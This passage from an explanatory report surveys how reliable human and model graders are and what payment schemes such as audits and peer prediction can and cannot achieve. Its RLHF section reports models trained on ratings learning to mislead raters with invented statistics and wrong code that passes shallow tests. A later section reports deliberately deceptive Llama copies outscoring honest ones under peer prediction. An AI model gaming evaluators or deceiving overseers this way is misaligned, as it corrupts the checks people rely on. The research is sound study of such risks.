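However, GPT-5 matched the judges on only 83.6% of 560 proofs from an undergraduate competition. Similarly, GPT-5.2 Pro got 82% of verdicts right on university-level proofs in QEDBench. Models therefore seem to nearly match human graders only on school-level competition problems with a pass-or-fail verdict.

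Experts agree less when they judge several qualities on a scale. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians scored answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information and clarity. Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. Even after these discussions, kappa between pairs of clinicians averaged only 0.32.

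The clinicians' kappa was low partly because many scores were near the top of the scale. The best answering models averaged about 4.5, and when scores vary so little, kappa can be low even if no two clinicians differ by more than a point. Some criteria are also partly matters of opinion. Five LLM graders agreed with one another more than the clinicians did, with an average kappa of 0.53, but their average kappa with the clinicians was 0.22. The models may share mistakes, or the clinicians may be inconsistent. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which without an independent definition of a correct answer.

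The same problem affects their finding on bias. The clinicians were less swayed by length than most of the models, but they seemed to favour answers by other people, whose odds of a higher score were 2.65 times as high. Yet *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which first reported the scores the clinicians gave, found that every model's answers scored higher than those written by clinicians. The preference must therefore be relative to some other standard, such as the LLM graders' scores. If that is the standard, the preference could partly reflect those graders' bias against answers written by people.

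Tallam, in the Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 284 papers in which people evaluated long texts written by models. More than half of the papers gave no figure for how well their raters agreed, and fewer than a third explained how the researchers settled disagreements.

### Experts outside their field

A strong competition mathematician can follow most competition proofs, but a science question may depend on specialised knowledge that even a very capable outsider can't learn in half an hour. GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not be enough to answer them.

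*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises results in which people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after excluding cases that the experts later identified as faulty. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted web access.

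Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25% right on average. Someone who knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest gets an average share of $k + (1-k)/4$ right. Under this assumption, the outsiders knew the answers to 12% of the questions and the experts to 53%.

These people were answering questions, not grading answers, but grading a choice of option given without reasoning is much the same task. Suppose the rater accepts an answer only if it matches their own choice, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. An outsider would then accept 34% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones, so their verdicts would carry very little information. An expert would accept 65% of correct answers and about 12% of wrong ones. Reasoning that the rater can check would help both, but following it may take the same specialised knowledge as answering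 the question.

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions from the full set that both expert checkers answered correctly and most people outside the field got wrong. This selection makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also guarantees those experts a perfect score. Experts' 65% accuracy on the full set is a better guide to how often an expert is right.

Raters can abstain from questions outside their field, but only if they recognise their limits. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code written by OpenAI's ChatGPT. The contractors declined only 4% of the tasks, usually because a task was broken or wasn't in English. Yet the researchers found that the contractors sometimes lacked knowledge they needed, for instance of a particular Python library.

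### Short deadlines and convincing mistakes

Wrong answers rarely include a warning. Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues analysed, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 produced all but five of those. Raters therefore usually have to find the error themselves, and a common way of training models may make this harder.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that the second scores highly. This rewards answers for looking right to a rater. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training also makes wrong answers harder to recognise.

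The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, 35 raters hired through the freelance site Upwork saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The raters had three minutes to choose the right answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write tests and run the program. The researchers knew the right verdicts because people without a time limit had settled the reading questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

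The table shows how raters did before and after training. The first reading model trained on ratings of similar arguments, and the second on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
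|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, although hardly more of them were correct. In programming, the share of wrong answers that raters rejected fell from about 70% to 52%. In the first reading experiment, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

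The programmers spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540 for the untrained model, and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less of an effort. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five of a rater's tests, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on testing. In the reading task, the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including statistics.

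Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train the programming model on, so they rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly wrote simple tests. The raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with whether the program was actually correct (0.49). When the researchers rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often.

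The results probably overstate the danger for raters who have enough time. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they had little choice but to trust the argument. Because everyone had the same limit, the experiment can't show how much more time would have helped. The models were also small ones from 2023. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes might be more convincing. The experiment does show that a standard training method can make raters less accurate without anyone intending it.

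Fatigue is harder to assess. The 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus each gave about 430 verdicts on average over four weeks, or roughly 15 a day. Agreement over the whole collection wouldn't show whether their verdicts got worse during the day.

### Help from a model's criticism

A model can also help raters find errors. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on faults in an answer. They used RLHF, which could in principle have taught the model to write convincing but false criticism. To reduce this risk, they had contractors insert subtle bugs into code and describe each one. Contractors who later rated the criticism could then check whether it had found the known bug.

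CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, even though the contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per review. When ChatGPT had introduced the bugs itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers attribute the contractors' weaker performance mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They also think some people could outperform CriticGPT.

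CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments found more real problems than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have been better at filtering out false alarms than at finding problems the model had missed.

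The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the model reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without any criticism, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

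The 24% covers only answers that the model had flagged, so it doesn't show that criticism makes reviewers four times as good at finding errors. Suppose 6% of all the answers were poor, and the model flagged a quarter of all the answers, including every poor one. Then 24% of the flagged answers would be poor, even if the criticism didn't help anyone see the errors. The model would still be useful, because it would narrow down which answers reviewers need to check. Some reviewers may also have believed criticism that was wrong.

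The Open Proof Corpus (2025) began giving its human judges a short summary of each proof after they had graded several hundred. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the summaries and listed up to four possible errors in each proof. Its prompt told it to report anything doubtful but not to give a verdict. The judges said the summaries made them considerably faster and better at detecting errors.

To test whether the summaries biased the judges, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini grade proofs and compared its agreement with the judges before and after the summaries began. They found no significant difference and concluded that there was no bias. The result is evidence against a large bias, but it doesn't rule out a small one, and the mix of problems changed during the four weeks, which could have hidden an effect. Agreement should also have risen if the summaries had helped judges find real errors that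 o4-mini also found. It didn't rise significantly, which gives some reason to doubt that the judges became much more accurate, although they may well have become faster.

### Following the model's suggestion

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of five people labelled quotations, some with GPT-4's suggested labels in view. At least three of the five chose 81% to 87% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. This overlap was at least 40% higher than when people labelled without suggestions. All five were also more likely to agree when the suggested labels were already filled in.

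Anchoring can therefore raise agreement between raters without making them more accurate. It can also make the model look better than it is. Tallam, apparently describing the same study, reports that the model scored higher when the researchers tested it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Those people were more confident but no faster.

A smaller test found a weaker effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelled the emotions in 40 texts while seeing a model's labels, and agreed with the model on 70% to 80% of them. Without the model's labels, their agreement with it fell only slightly, but they took about 50% longer. With two people and so few texts, this is weak evidence that anchoring is harmless.

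Both experiments used subjective labels, which a rater can't check. A programmer who doubts a suggested verdict can run the code, so anchoring is probably weaker for technical answers that are easy to test. It may be just as strong when the rater lacks the time or knowledge to test the answer. A simple precaution is to have raters record a verdict before they see the model's. Dekoninck and colleagues instead withheld o4-mini's summaries from the judges when testing how well the model could choose the best of several proofs.

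Raters can also consult a model without telling anyone. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text. The share could be quite different among people who grade technical answers today, because summarising is especially easy to hand to a chatbot and chatbots are much more capable than they were in 2023.

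When raters secretly use a language model, their "human" verdicts contain the model's errors. Suppose a third of the raters copy a model that rejects only 25% of wrong answers, while the rest reject 95%. On average, the raters then reject about 72% of wrong answers instead of 95%. Raters who copy the same model also agree with one another, so measuring agreement would make them look reliable. Asking for written justifications, as the Open Proof Corpus did, is less of a safeguard now that a chatbot can write those too. Recruiting people personally probably helps, and payment rules and hidden test questions can also discourage careless work.

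### What an expert verdict costs

The Rwandan clinicians received about $9.17 for each answer they evaluated. Two clinicians scored each answer, so both scores together cost about $18 if each clinician received the full fee. The most expensive LLM grader in the study by Williams and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, cost about $0.12 per answer, roughly one seventy-fifth of one clinician's fee, but its scores were equivalent to the clinicians' on only four of the 11 criteria.

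According to Rutunda and colleagues, a language model's answer in English cost an average of $0.0035. One clinician's evaluation cost about 2,600 times as much, so it is impractical for experts to check every answer, even when the experts are accurate.

Human grading is expensive mainly because it takes so much time. The experts who graded university-level proofs for QEDBench spent an average of about 44 minutes on each proof, including second opinions. Wen and colleagues allowed raters ten minutes per program, and even that pace would limit a rater to 48 programs in an eight-hour day. Those raters got nearly a third of the verdicts wrong when judging programs from the model before it had any RLHF training.

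Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues estimated that if each asked one question every working day, evaluating all the answers this way would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' fee. At the full fee, the same budget would pay for one clinician's check on about one answer in ten.

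## How can raters be paid to be careful when nobody has the answers?

Paying raters a bonus when an expert confirms their verdict can make careful grading worthwhile, but the bonuses have to be large and someone has to know some of the answers. Peer prediction needs no known answers because it scores each rater's report against other raters' reports, but it fails when raters can copy the same chatbot. Most of its guarantees are mathematical, and experiments on people have had mixed results.

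Checking a proof may take half an hour and typing "correct" takes a second, but the requester who pays for the verdict sees the same word either way. Timing sometimes exposes careless raters. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) reports that staff at the news site Slashdot noticed users rating comments faster than anyone could have read them. But a rater can avoid this kind of detection by waiting before typing "correct".

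### Gold questions and audits

A requester can secretly mix in gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, or have an expert audit a random sample of the verdicts afterwards. Suppose an expert audits each verdict with probability $q$, and the rater earns a bonus $B$ if the audited verdict is right. A careful rater is right with probability $a$ but spends effort worth $c$, and a careless one is right with probability $g$. On average, the careful rater gains $qBa - c$ per verdict and the careless one gains $qBg$, so care pays when

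$$qB(a-g) \ge c$$

If careful checking takes half an hour that the rater values at $30, an expert audits one verdict in ten, and care raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, the bonus for a verdict that an audit finds correct must be at least 30/(0.1 × 0.3) = $1,000 to make care worthwhile. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, derive the same condition for any reward that depends on the audited report.

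Auditing fewer verdicts saves expert time but doesn't reduce the average bonus. At the minimum bonus, $qB$ is always $100, so a careful rater earns an average bonus of $90 per verdict, and a careless one would earn $60. The requester can recover some of this money by lowering the fixed fee, but raters may then refuse the work because they could earn little or nothing for hours of it.

If 90% of the answers are correct, a rater who always says "correct" is as accurate as the careful rater, so no bonus for right verdicts makes it worthwhile to be careful. The requester can fix this by choosing the mix of gold questions. If half of them show the rater a wrong answer, always saying "correct" earns the bonus only half the time, and the bonus needed at $q = 0.1$ is $750. But raters who learn of this mix have a reason to reject doubtful answers more often than they should, because only the gold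 questions affect their pay.

The auditor doesn't have to be perfect. If the auditor is right 95% of the time and errs independently of the rater, the careful rater matches the audit 86% of the time and the careless one 59%, and the bonus rises only to about $1,111. Shared errors are more harmful. A rater who finds a flaw the auditor missed loses the bonus because they were right.

Gold questions work only while raters can't recognise them. Once an expert has solved a gold question, the requester can use it to test hundreds of raters, but raters who compare notes will learn which questions keep coming back. If the mistakes in gold questions are obvious, a rater can catch them at a glance and still miss subtle errors in the real work. An audit is harder to anticipate because the expert can choose which verdict to check after the rater has submitted it.

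Testing raters only at the start is weaker still. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, credit David Evans of the online school Udacity with pointing out that students may do their best on the assignments that qualify them to grade and put in less effort afterwards. They also argue that using enough random checks and known-answer tasks to motivate raters wastes a great deal of effort, so they look for another method.

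Reputation can replace part of the bonus. If a rater's record determines future work, a failed audit costs more than one payment. But even a careful rater who is right 90% of the time fails one audit in ten, so a requester should judge the record over many audits. If the requester keeps only raters who pass at least 16 of 20, about 96% of raters with 90% accuracy will stay, compared with about 5% of raters with 60% accuracy. Collecting 20 audits takes about 200 verdicts when an expert checks one in ten. The requester still needs audits or gold questions to know whose record is good.

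GPQA, the set of difficult science questions on which experts scored 65% and skilled outsiders 34%, is a real example of bonus payments. Question writers earned bonuses when experts answered correctly and when outsiders failed, and the people who tested the questions earned one for each correct answer. Every question therefore served as a gold question, with the writer's answer as the key. The bonuses gave testers a reason to work hard and writers a reason to make questions difficult but answerable.

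Bonuses of this kind are a weak incentive for people who can't do the task well. On GPQA, the experts scored 40 percentage points above guessing, and the outsiders only 9. If a serious attempt cost each of them $30, the bonus would have to be $75 for an expert and about $333 for an outsider to make trying worthwhile. The scheme also depended on the writers getting the answer key right, since a tester who disagreed with a faulty key would lose the bonus.

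### Paying for a good forecast of another rater

Paying raters for agreeing with each other is the obvious substitute for an answer key, but Miller and colleagues show why it can make an honest rater lie. In their example, half of all products are good. A buyer likes a good product with probability 0.85 and a bad one with probability 0.45. A buyer who dislikes a product concludes that it is probably bad, but she still thinks the next buyer has a 0.54 probability of liking it. If she is paid only for agreement, she earns more on average by saying that she liked it.

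Their solution, which the journal *Management Science* published in 2005, is to turn each report into a forecast. The requester calculates how likely a second rater is to like the product, given the first rater's report. The probability is 0.54 if she reports disliking it and 0.71 if she reports liking it. The requester then pays her according to how well the forecast fits what the second rater reports, for example by the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that report. A buyer who disliked the product expects a score of

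$$0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 \approx -0.69$$

if she is honest. If she claims to have liked it, she expects

$$0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 \approx -0.75$$

so honesty pays more. The requester can add a constant to make the payments positive, and multiply the scores by a large enough number to cover the cost of careful work.

Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no rater gains by changing strategy while the others stay honest. The proof assumes that the requester knows how common good products are and how raters tend to perceive products of different quality. It also assumes that raters share those beliefs, care only about their average payment, and make independent errors when rating a product of a given quality.

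But the scheme has other equilibria besides honesty. If every rater says "I liked it" without trying the product, each scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34, which is higher than the honest raters' average of about −0.63. Miller and colleagues suggest making collusion harder by choosing the second rater at random after the reports are in. That helps against private deals between two raters, but not when everyone follows the same obvious habit.

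A rater can also know something about the second rater that the requester doesn't. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who can predict what the computer scientists will think of a proposal, and adjusts her own report accordingly. A rater of technical answers might find a subtle flaw in a proof and know that most other raters will miss it. If she reports the flaw, the requester will forecast that others will report it too, and she will lose money when they don't. Miller and colleagues recommend letting raters report such knowledge separately, so the requester can forecast better.

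### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, makes that extra report part of the method. Each rater gives a verdict and predicts what share of the other raters will give each verdict. A verdict earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the raters predicted:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\text{actual share of raters giving the verdict}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}$$

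Suppose 30% of raters say that a proof is wrong, and raters had typically predicted 20%. Each rater in that 30% scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. The other 70% say that the proof is correct, against a typical prediction of 80%, so each of them scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

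Raters do best by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A rater who has found a flaw expects more of the others to find it than a rater who missed it does. She therefore expects "wrong" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the group predicts. This holds even if she expects to be in the minority. Prelec proves that truthful answers maximise a respondent's expected score, provided that the others are truthful too and that everyone draws the right conclusions from shared background beliefs. The requester doesn't have to know what those beliefs are.

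The guarantee also requires a very large number of respondents, which is practical for an opinion survey but rarely for grading. If each careful verdict costs $30, having 50 raters check one proof costs $1,500. Dasgupta and Ghosh also point out that Prelec's method is designed for people who already have an opinion, while a rater has to work to form one. Raters can also report honestly and still share a misunderstanding.

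### Subtracting the agreement that chance would give

Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme relies on each rater judging many answers. It rewards two raters for giving the same verdict on an answer they both judged, then subtracts how often their verdicts would match on different answers. Raters who always say "correct" match just as often on different answers, so they earn nothing.

Suppose 60% of the answers are correct and two honest raters are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Their verdicts agree with probability

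$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

Each of them says "correct" on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the answers. If we compare one rater's verdict on one answer with the other's verdict on an unrelated answer, the verdicts match with probability

$$0.58^2 + 0.42^2 \approx 0.51$$

Their score is the difference, about 0.31. The table compares them with two raters who always say "correct" and two who copy the same chatbot. The chatbot always gives the same verdict on a given answer, and it says "correct" 58% of the time.

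| What both raters do | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement on different answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade honestly | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Always say "correct" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the same chatbot | 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Paying for plain agreement rewards raters who always say "correct" more than honest ones. The subtraction reverses this, but it makes copying the chatbot the most profitable choice. The score doesn't depend on the chatbot's accuracy, so copiers would still get 0.49 if its verdicts were unrelated to the truth.

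Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof excludes this case because it assumes that a rater who makes no effort is right half the time and that there is no shared source to copy. It also assumes that each answer belongs to one of two types, such as correct or wrong, and that careful raters are right at least half the time. The requester doesn't need to know each rater's accuracy. Under these assumptions, careful and honest work is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any rater more. If each answer has even a small chance of reaching a trusted rater, who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, careful and honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

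Many grading tasks have more than two verdicts. A proof might get any grade from 0 to 7, and two raters who give it 6 and 7 have nearly agreed. Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extend the method to such cases with a rule called Correlated Agreement. For each pair of grades $h$ and $l$, the requester calculates

$$\Delta(h,l) = P(h,l) - P(h)\,P(l)$$

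where $P(h,l)$ is how often two raters give those grades to the same proof, and $P(h)P(l)$ is how often that would happen by chance. If the difference is positive, the pair counts as agreement. So 6 and 7 count as agreement if they occur together more often than chance, even though the grades differ. The score is again agreement on the same proof minus agreement on different proofs.

Under this rule, no combination of strategies pays raters more than honest reporting, and reporting without looking at the work always pays less. The requester needs to know only which pairs of grades tend to occur together, and can learn this from reports on many tasks, though the guarantee is then slightly weaker. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly the best choice if no two grades have the same pattern of positive and negative differences. If grades 6 and 7 have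 the same pattern, a rater gets the same score for reporting either one, and so has no incentive to distinguish between them.

### The objection from cheap signals

Gao and colleagues argue that copying exposes a general weakness in peer prediction. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. Students can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance, and if they all grade by those features, their grades will agree even if nobody has read the essays. Gao and colleagues call such information a low-quality signal. A chatbot's verdict works the same way, since any rater can get it with almost no effort.

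No payment rule can guarantee that honest work pays best if it uses only the raters' reports and the distribution of careful reports isn't known in advance. This can be proved for any such rule with a case in which a low-quality signal, available without effort, has the same statistical pattern as careful judgments. The rule pays the same for both, so every rater is better off using the low-quality signal.

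Their remedy is to audit some reports by comparing them with trusted ones, such as a teaching assistant's grades. Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the applicable peer-prediction rules they know of, combining audits with peer prediction requires more audits than paying a fixed amount for unaudited reports. The fixed payment also gives a stronger guarantee, because careful work is then a rater's best choice whatever the other raters do.

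To put the earlier example in dollars, we can make each point of the peer-prediction score worth $1,000 and assume that the chatbot's verdicts are unrelated to the truth. We score audited verdicts the same way, but use the auditor's correct verdict in place of the second rater's. A careful rater matches the auditor 90% of the time, compared with about 52% by chance, so the rater's score is about 0.38.

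| Payment for one verdict | Both raters work carefully | Both copy the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction, no audit | $307 | $487 |
| Audit | $384 | $0 |

Careful work costs the rater $30. If unaudited verdicts earn a fixed fee, auditing about 8% of verdicts is enough, because 0.08 × $384 is just over $30. If unaudited verdicts earn the peer-prediction payment, copying pays $180 more than careful work on each of them, and the audits have to make up for that too. The expert then has to audit about 37% of the verdicts for careful work to pay both raters more than copying.

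This comparison counts only audits. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the requester nothing, which is reasonable for course grades or points on a website but not for cash. They leave the problem of minimising audits and payments together to future work.

Audits also become a weaker incentive as chatbots improve. In the audit formula, $g$ is the accuracy a rater can reach without effort. If a free chatbot is right 85% of the time and a careful rater 90%, the bonus needed at $q = 0.1$ rises from $1,000 to $6,000. If the chatbot is as accurate as the careful rater, no bonus will make careful work pay. Gao and colleagues note that a requester wouldn't want raters to make the effort if they could be perfectly accurate without it. But a chatbot that is only as accurate as a careful rater is still a problem if the requester is paying for a second opinion, because it may make the same mistakes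 as the model that wrote the answers.

One reply to the objection is to use the few trusted reports more efficiently. Gao and colleagues describe a proposal by de Alfaro and others (2015) that arranges students in layers. Teachers check the top layer, and peer prediction motivates each layer below it. Honest work is then the only equilibrium if the top layer's incentives are strong enough, but all students must know which layer they are in. Gao and colleagues also suggest making the chance of an audit depend on the reports. For example, a requester could audit a rater more often if the rater's verdicts closely match a popular chatbot's.

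### What experiments on people have found

Gao and colleagues cite three studies from 2011 to 2014 in which people reported truthfully under peer-prediction payments, and a fourth, from 2014, in which they settled on uninformative reports. The fourth study shows that people can discover the strategies that the theory warns about. These experiments took place before ordinary workers had chatbots, which make it much easier to coordinate without communicating.

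The evidence for audits with fixed pay comes from a classroom. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown say that a peer-grading system of this kind they had introduced earlier worked well over three years of a large class. They were evaluating their own system, and students who want good grades may respond differently from workers who want to finish quickly.

Miller and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which people learned, with training and feedback, that honest reports earned the most under a scoring rule. In a 1973 experiment, people had trouble with rules that mixed positive and negative payments. Even careful raters will sometimes lose money under peer prediction, and Miller and colleagues warn that they may blame their honesty instead of bad luck. Few raters will check the mathematics themselves, and a bonus for passing an audit is much easier to explain.

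### Scoring what a rater adds to a chatbot

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more recent way to handle signals that take raters little effort to get, such as a chatbot's verdicts. The requester collects a chatbot's verdicts on the same tasks, groups the tasks by verdict, and applies Correlated Agreement within each group. For example, to see whether two raters agree more than chance would predict on answers the chatbot called correct, the requester compares their agreement on the same answer with their agreement across two different answers from that group.

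If both raters copy that chatbot exactly, they agree equally often in both comparisons and score 0. Honest raters still earn something because they notice differences between answers that the chatbot treats alike. In the example with 60% correct answers, honest raters would score about 0.20 if the chatbot judged 80% of both correct and wrong answers accurately, and about 0.11 if it judged 90% accurately, assuming its errors were independent of theirs. The requester would therefore have to pay more per point as chatbots improved.

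In practice, a rater may use a different chatbot from the requester, or get a different reply from the same one. To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues took labels that people had given to 3,459 social-media comments and 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, and generated more labels with five language models, including GPT-4. After accounting for the requester's labels, they found that the models' labels were still correlated with one another and with people's. This correlation violates the assumptions behind Zhang and colleagues' strongest guarantee, which covers every way of cheating.

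When the rater and the requester used the same model, two people's labels were still more closely related to each other than a person's labels were to the model's, or than two sets of the model's labels were to each other. That condition supports a weaker guarantee that honest work beats copying the model or answering at random, whether on some tasks or all of them. It may not beat a strategy that combines the rater's own judgment with the model's verdict on each task, such as saying "wrong" if either finds a mistake. Zhang and colleagues regard such strategies as unrealistic for raters who want to save effort. For technical answers, though, a rater who works carefully and then consults a model may be doing a good job.

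They also measured how well the method identified cheaters. They replaced some workers in the data with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Plain agreement | Correlated Agreement | Correlated Agreement using the chatbot's labels |
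|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new method greatly improved on ordinary Correlated Agreement only for preferences between chatbot answers, but it was more dependable. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds for that task, ordinary Correlated Agreement scored 0.43 or less, so it ranked cheaters above honest workers more often than not. The corresponding figure for the new method was 0.77. When the crowd had no chatbot users, older statistical methods often did better.

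Nobody in this experiment was paid under the new rule, so it tests whether the scores can identify simulated cheaters, not whether they make people work harder. The tasks were also matters of opinion, and Zhang and colleagues limit their method to work that people do better than chatbots, a limit that matters more for technical answers. Online workers sometimes use chatbots secretly, so some of the "real workers" in such data may be copying too.

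### Peer prediction between language models

Language models don't get bored or want money, but developers train them with numerical rewards, and a peer-prediction score can serve as one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question. A separate model, which they call the expert although it can be very small, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after it sees another's. The model whose answer served as the clue receives

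$$\log \Pr(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \log \Pr(\text{other answer})$$

An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what the other models wrote. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a misleading answer is little help in predicting what they wrote. As in the older work, Qiu and colleagues prove that answering honestly is an equilibrium if all the models share the same background beliefs, and approximately an equilibrium if there are many models with varied beliefs. The theorems don't cover models that coordinate.

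In the main experiment, they first trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. The questions came from a set of 37,079 on mathematics, science, law and other subjects, and the training didn't use the answer keys. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert was a tiny model with 135 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training on verdicts from an LLM grader with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

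The scores were much less useful for deciding whether a particular answer was right. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with the best expert and 0.24 with the best LLM grader. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low figures to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. That explains only a little, since bell-shaped scores that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of about 0.8. As with proofs, averages can hide unreliable grades. Averaging the scores by subject raised their correlation with accuracy to 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but it was −0.56 in general knowledge.

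The method can also reward a dishonest majority. With four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when one of the four was told to deceive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a smaller expert of 360 million parameters, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were inconsistent when three were. This resembles the problem of raters who share a chatbot, although the deceptive models had only their instructions in common.

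Small experts often worked better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and has to rely more on the clue. But size isn't a reliable guide. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.10 with the 135-million-parameter expert, 0.19 with the 500-million one and −0.16 with the 7-billion one. With the largest expert, then, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best.

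## Why does a chain of evaluators never end by itself?

A chain of evaluators never ends by itself because each new evaluator's verdicts also need checking. Adding more graders can't settle whether the verdicts are right if the verdicts are the only evidence. Disagreement shows that at least one grader is wrong, but graders can also agree on a wrong verdict. Ending the chain requires information that doesn't come from graders' verdicts, although a little is sometimes enough.

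Even methods designed to do without known answers, such as panels of models and peer prediction, tend to need some in the end.

### The regress as an argument

Suppose a company uses a language model to check engineering calculations and wants to know whether it can rely on the verdicts. It could have a stronger model grade them, and a third model grade the second. The argument that this can't succeed has four steps.

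1. A verdict is worth only as much as its grader's reliability.
2. To find out how reliable a grader is, we have to compare its verdicts with the truth or with another grader's verdicts.
3. If we don't know the truth, we can only compare it with another grader.
4. What that comparison tells us depends on how reliable the other grader is, which returns us to step 2.

If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, its acceptance is no evidence that an answer is correct.

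The second step is more open to question, because we might trust a grader for its clear explanations or its record on past exams. But whoever judges whether the explanations are right is another grader. A record on past exams shows how well the grader's judgments match the truth, provided the answer keys are right, but only for those exams. We still have to assume that the grader does equally well on new questions.

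*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) calls this an infinite validation chain and traces it to Plato's *Republic*, where a ship's owner who knows little about navigation has to choose a pilot from a crew who all claim to be the best. A vote among the sailors won't help if they know no more than the owner.

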